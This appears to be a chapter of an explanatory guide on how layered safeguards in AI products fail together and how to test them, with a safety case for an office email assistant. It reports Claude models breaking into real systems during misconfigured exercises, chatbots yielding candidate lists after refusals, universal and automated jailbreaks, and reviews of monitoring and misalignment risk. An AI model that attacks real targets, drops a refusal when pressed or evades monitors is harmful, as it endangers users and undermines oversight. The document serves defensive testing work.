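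Approvers also have to be free to refuse. If the buyer's manager complains each time a supplier waits ten minutes, the buyer will learn to approve requests quickly. For the same reason, silence should never count as consent. If the buyer is at lunch when the request about the rival's prices arrives, the email should not be sent until she comes back and approves it.

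## How much protection do the safeguards give together, and how is it tested?

The buyer's approval is one of several safeguards between a hidden instruction and a leaked price list. She will miss some bad emails, and so will the filters that run before her. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates usually gives a very small figure for how much gets past all of them, but that figure is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and they often don't.

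### When multiplying miss rates works

Suppose one check misses 5% of harmful cases, another misses 20%, and either can block a case on its own. The share that gets past both is

share the first check misses × share of those cases that the second also misses

If the first check misses 5% of cases, the second misses 20%, and their failures are independent, the second also misses 20% of the cases that get past the first. Together they miss 5% × 20%, or 1%, of all cases.

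Now suppose the checks share a weakness, such as a language that neither handles well, that defeats both in 2% of harmful cases. The first check misses another 3% of all harmful cases, and the second misses another 18%. If these other misses are independent within the remaining 98% of cases, they coincide in 3% × 18% ÷ 98%, or about 0.55% of all harmful cases. In total, about 2.55% of harmful cases get past both checks. The worst possible figure is 5%, when the second check misses everything that the first one misses.

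| | Second check's miss rate on cases the first missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 20% | 1% |
| Common weakness in 2% of cases | 51% | 2.55% |
| Complete overlap | 100% | 5% |

Testing each check separately can't distinguish these situations, because the separate miss rates are 5% and 20% in all three. The builder has to run both checks on the same cases and count how many get past both. For example, in the 2025 tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2% of attacks succeeded with the input classifier alone and 0.5% with both, so the output classifier missed about a quarter of what the input classifier had let through.

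Multiplying the checks' miss rates is also wrong for a cascade. A cascade stops a harmful case only if both checks catch it, so the second check adds misses instead of removing them.

A second check that is very similar to the first adds little protection, but it also blocks few additional harmless cases. Suppose two checks wrongly flag 1% and 2% of harmless cases, and either can block. The product wrongly blocks about 3% of them if the checks' errors are independent, but only 2% if the errors overlap completely.

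### Why safeguards fail together

A single setting can disable several safeguards. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting stopped both the blocking and the recording of flags. Separate incidents can also have a common cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four break-ins by Claude models during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner.

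Anthropic had left its cybersecurity filters off, as is standard in such exercises, so isolation from the internet was especially important. Claude's instructions also described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. Once the isolation failed, this description was false and probably weakened any caution Claude would otherwise have shown towards real targets.

Safeguards can also share an underlying model. A builder might use the same model to write answers, check them and search the logs for harm. If the model doesn't recognize a dangerous chemical procedure when writing an answer, it may well miss it again when checking. A model from another developer is likely to make somewhat different mistakes, although both may have been trained on much of the same text. A rule in code, such as a list of permitted addresses, usually adds more protection, because wording that gets past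 two filters has no effect on it.

Building safeguards with different technology doesn't help if they share a policy that is wrong. Suppose the people who wrote a chatbot's fraud policy forgot about fake invoices. The input filter, output filter, monitor and human reviewers all work from that policy, so they will all let fake invoices through. Complaints from victims may be the first sign of the mistake.

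Attackers make shared weaknesses more serious. The 2.55% figure is an average over a particular mix of harmful cases, and an attacker doesn't have to use that mix. Someone who discovers the language that defeats both checks can write every request in it, and the checks will miss all of them.

### When a check can't run

A check can also fail because its server is down or it takes too long to respond. Suppose the two independent checks run on one server that is down 1% of the time, and the product keeps running without them during outages. The share of harmful cases that gets past both rises from 1% to about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 1%). If each check had its own server and the outages were independent, the share would be about 1.2%. Attackers may also cause these failures, for instance by sending text so long that the filter times out.

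The safest response is to stop whatever the check was supposed to control. For the wholesaler's email that is plainly right, since a late email does little damage. But a public chatbot that shows an error page to someone in crisis may cause harm by stopping, and a product that stops too often puts its staff under pressure to remove the check. Builders should therefore choose a response for each safeguard in advance:

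| What has stopped working | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Permission check on documents | Answer only from documents open to all staff |
| Check on outgoing email | Hold the email |
| Weapons filter in a public chatbot | Send requests to a less capable model |
| Router for people in distress | Send everyone to the most careful model |
| Monitoring | Continue for a limited time, save the records and examine them later |

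The log should record such a case as "not checked". If it records "passed", an outage will look like a day with no violations.

### The test of chatbots' voting answers

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows why testers should use a product the way its users do. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took their questions from popular Google autocomplete searches and kept the exact wording. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of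 ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the results in a story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

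Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A banner that sends users to an official voting site, for instance, can't help someone who never sees Claude's own website. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* reports that about 50 experts questioned five models through developer interfaces before the 2024 election. The organizers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

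But if IFPG's comparison is right, the objection doesn't excuse Claude's result. Similar error rates on both routes would mean the website's safeguards did little to correct wrong deadlines. Someone could settle this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing the error counts, along with any warnings or links shown beside the answers.

The API results still matter to builders whose own products send voters' questions to Claude. They just aren't a measurement of Claude's website.

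### How to test a whole product

The wholesaler's builder should test the assistant through the office app, with the real search software, email policy and default settings. Testers need several kinds of account, because the head of HR can open files that the buyer can't. A public chatbot's answers may also depend on the user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this question by a team that thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

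Test results also depend on the language of the questions. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that a test in English alone would have missed.

Tests should include ordinary requests as well as attacks, because safeguards that block every attack can also make a product useless. They should also include users who keep asking after a refusal. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, all five declined at first, and a test that ended there would have given them all a perfect score. But four produced lists of candidates within two or three prompts, according to Bot Mutiny. NPR got around most refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry".

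The builder can find out what each safeguard contributes by switching it off and repeating the test with nothing else changed, much as ROGUE-AI's matched controls removed a single hazard. The builder also has to switch off overlapping safeguards together. If the injection filter and the address rule would each stop an attack, switching off only one doesn't change the result, and the builder might wrongly conclude that neither is necessary.

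Such tests should be run in a sealed copy of the product, with invented data and no connection to outside systems. When the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise that affected real people, the filters were off and AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic says this was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. The exercise revealed a lot about the model but could not measure how well Fable 5's filters would have worked.

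Any change to the model, the system prompt, a tool or a policy can make earlier test results out of date. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice, so results from before the update may not describe the current product.

Repeat tests also have to be large enough to detect a change. If an update doubles the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 2%, a test with 200 attacks will produce about four successes instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The builder needs about 2,300 attacks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same attacks before and after the update can reduce that number.

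### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the chatbot with 100 million exchanges a day has its staff read 10,000 random exchanges that no safeguard flagged, and they find nothing harmful. The highest share of harmful exchanges that is still plausible, *p*, is the one that would produce such a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

If a test of 10,000 exchanges finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. In a product that handles 100 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean about 30,000 harmful exchanges a day.

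In the earlier example, the same chatbot's filter missed only 50 harmful exchanges a day, but the clean sample is consistent with any number up to 30,000. To show that there were at most 50, staff would have to read about 6 million random exchanges without finding a harmful one, which would take 500,000 hours at five minutes each. The limit of 30,000 assumes that readers recognize every harmful exchange. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 60,000 a day.

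The builder can learn more from the same amount of reading by choosing which exchanges to read. Suppose 100,000 exchanges a day score just below the filter's threshold. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of them and find none harmful, there are probably no more than 30 harmful ones among the 100,000. This check doesn't measure harm that the filter scores near zero. Planting known attacks takes even less reading. If the filter catches all 300 planted attacks, its miss rate is probably below about 1%, but only for the kinds of attacks that the testers thought to plant.

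Software can search every record when the signs of harm are specific enough. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out transcripts of some other exercises that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for the evaluation organization METR, and found the fourth incident.

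Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, although it still depends on one Claude model recognizing misconduct by another.

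A sample from one week can also be a poor guide to use in another. Anthropic told NPR that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations between September 21 and 27. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. The second category is much broader, so the two figures don't measure the increase in requests for voting advice. But people also asked for help choosing much more often in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests, so a September sample is a poor guide to how many requests an election safeguard must handle in November.

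### How much effort the safeguards withstand

Even a low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 2.55% chance of getting past both checks, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 73%. The time an expert takes to defeat the safeguards is therefore a useful measure of protection against determined attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on the system with the stronger safeguards. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the strength of the safeguards varied between models and kinds of request.

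The fortyfold increase is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder, but it doesn't establish that the better system is safe. If the first attack took ten minutes, the second would take less than seven hours. A universal jailbreak also takes much effort only for the person who finds it. Others can copy it until the developer notices and fixes the weakness, so quick detection matters as well as the initial difficulty.

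Automation may reduce the expert time needed to break safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that withstands a week of human effort may fail much sooner once attackers have such a tool.

The results also depend on which attacks the testers choose. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attacks can make tests of monitors misleading. A monitor that catches every crude attack may miss most of the subtle ones. Similarly, the filter Jev did much better on blatant requests than on a more varied set.

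### METR's reviews

METR has examined whether safeguards would contain a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Most of this work concerns how developers use models internally, so it applies only indirectly to an office assistant.

As part of its main argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the damage if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment were unknown and present in most of the model's behaviour.

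Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

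The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is much less reassuring than strong safeguards would be, since it gets weaker with every improvement in the model. A safeguard can remain effective when a more capable model replaces the current one, although the developer has to test it again.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limited capabilities of the models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The same kind of argument now has to hold for much stronger models.

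The 2026 review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Outside readers would still have more reason for confidence if the reviewers could run their own tests.

METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring directly in a pilot exercise that uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The result shows that outsiders can find problems that a developer has overlooked. It doesn't show that the monitoring was useless, since the purpose of the exercise was to find weaknesses.

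### A safety case for the wholesaler's assistant

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. A safety case has to connect test results to a specific harm, because a customer can't work out from "our filter catches 95% of attacks" how many contracts will leak.

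For the wholesaler, the main claim could be that someone who sends the company a malicious document is very unlikely to obtain confidential files through the assistant. That claim depends on several others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data can leave only by email | A list of every route out, with an attempt to use each one | A new tool or connection |
| The mail software rejects unapproved addresses | Tests of the code, including when the contact list is unavailable | A change to the code or the list |
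| Buyers stop harmful emails to approved suppliers | The share of planted harmful requests that they refuse | A large rise in approval requests |
| The safeguards rarely fail together | Attacks on the whole product, and a list of shared settings, models and policies | A new attack that gets past several at once |
| Staff discover and contain a leak within a day | A staged leak, timed from the first email to the response | Fewer staff or missing logs |

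The builder must then estimate how much harm remains. If the wholesaler receives 200 malicious documents a year and one in 1,000 causes a leak, it should expect a leak about once every five years. In the safety case, the builder should state who decided that this rate is acceptable, what a leak would cost, and how many legitimate emails the safeguards block.

The leak rate of one in 1,000 is an estimate from tests, so the safety case has to include its uncertainty. If 1,000 test attacks produced one leak, the true rate could plausibly be more than four times as high, which would mean nearly one leak a year. The wholesaler also can't be sure how many malicious documents it receives, because it counts only the ones that somebody notices.

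Someone other than the builder should try to disprove each claim, and should have enough access to test the actual product. The customer should also know when the safety case stops being valid. If the builder replaces the model or gives the assistant a web browser, the old evidence may no longer apply, and the builder should repeat the affected tests before staff use the new version.
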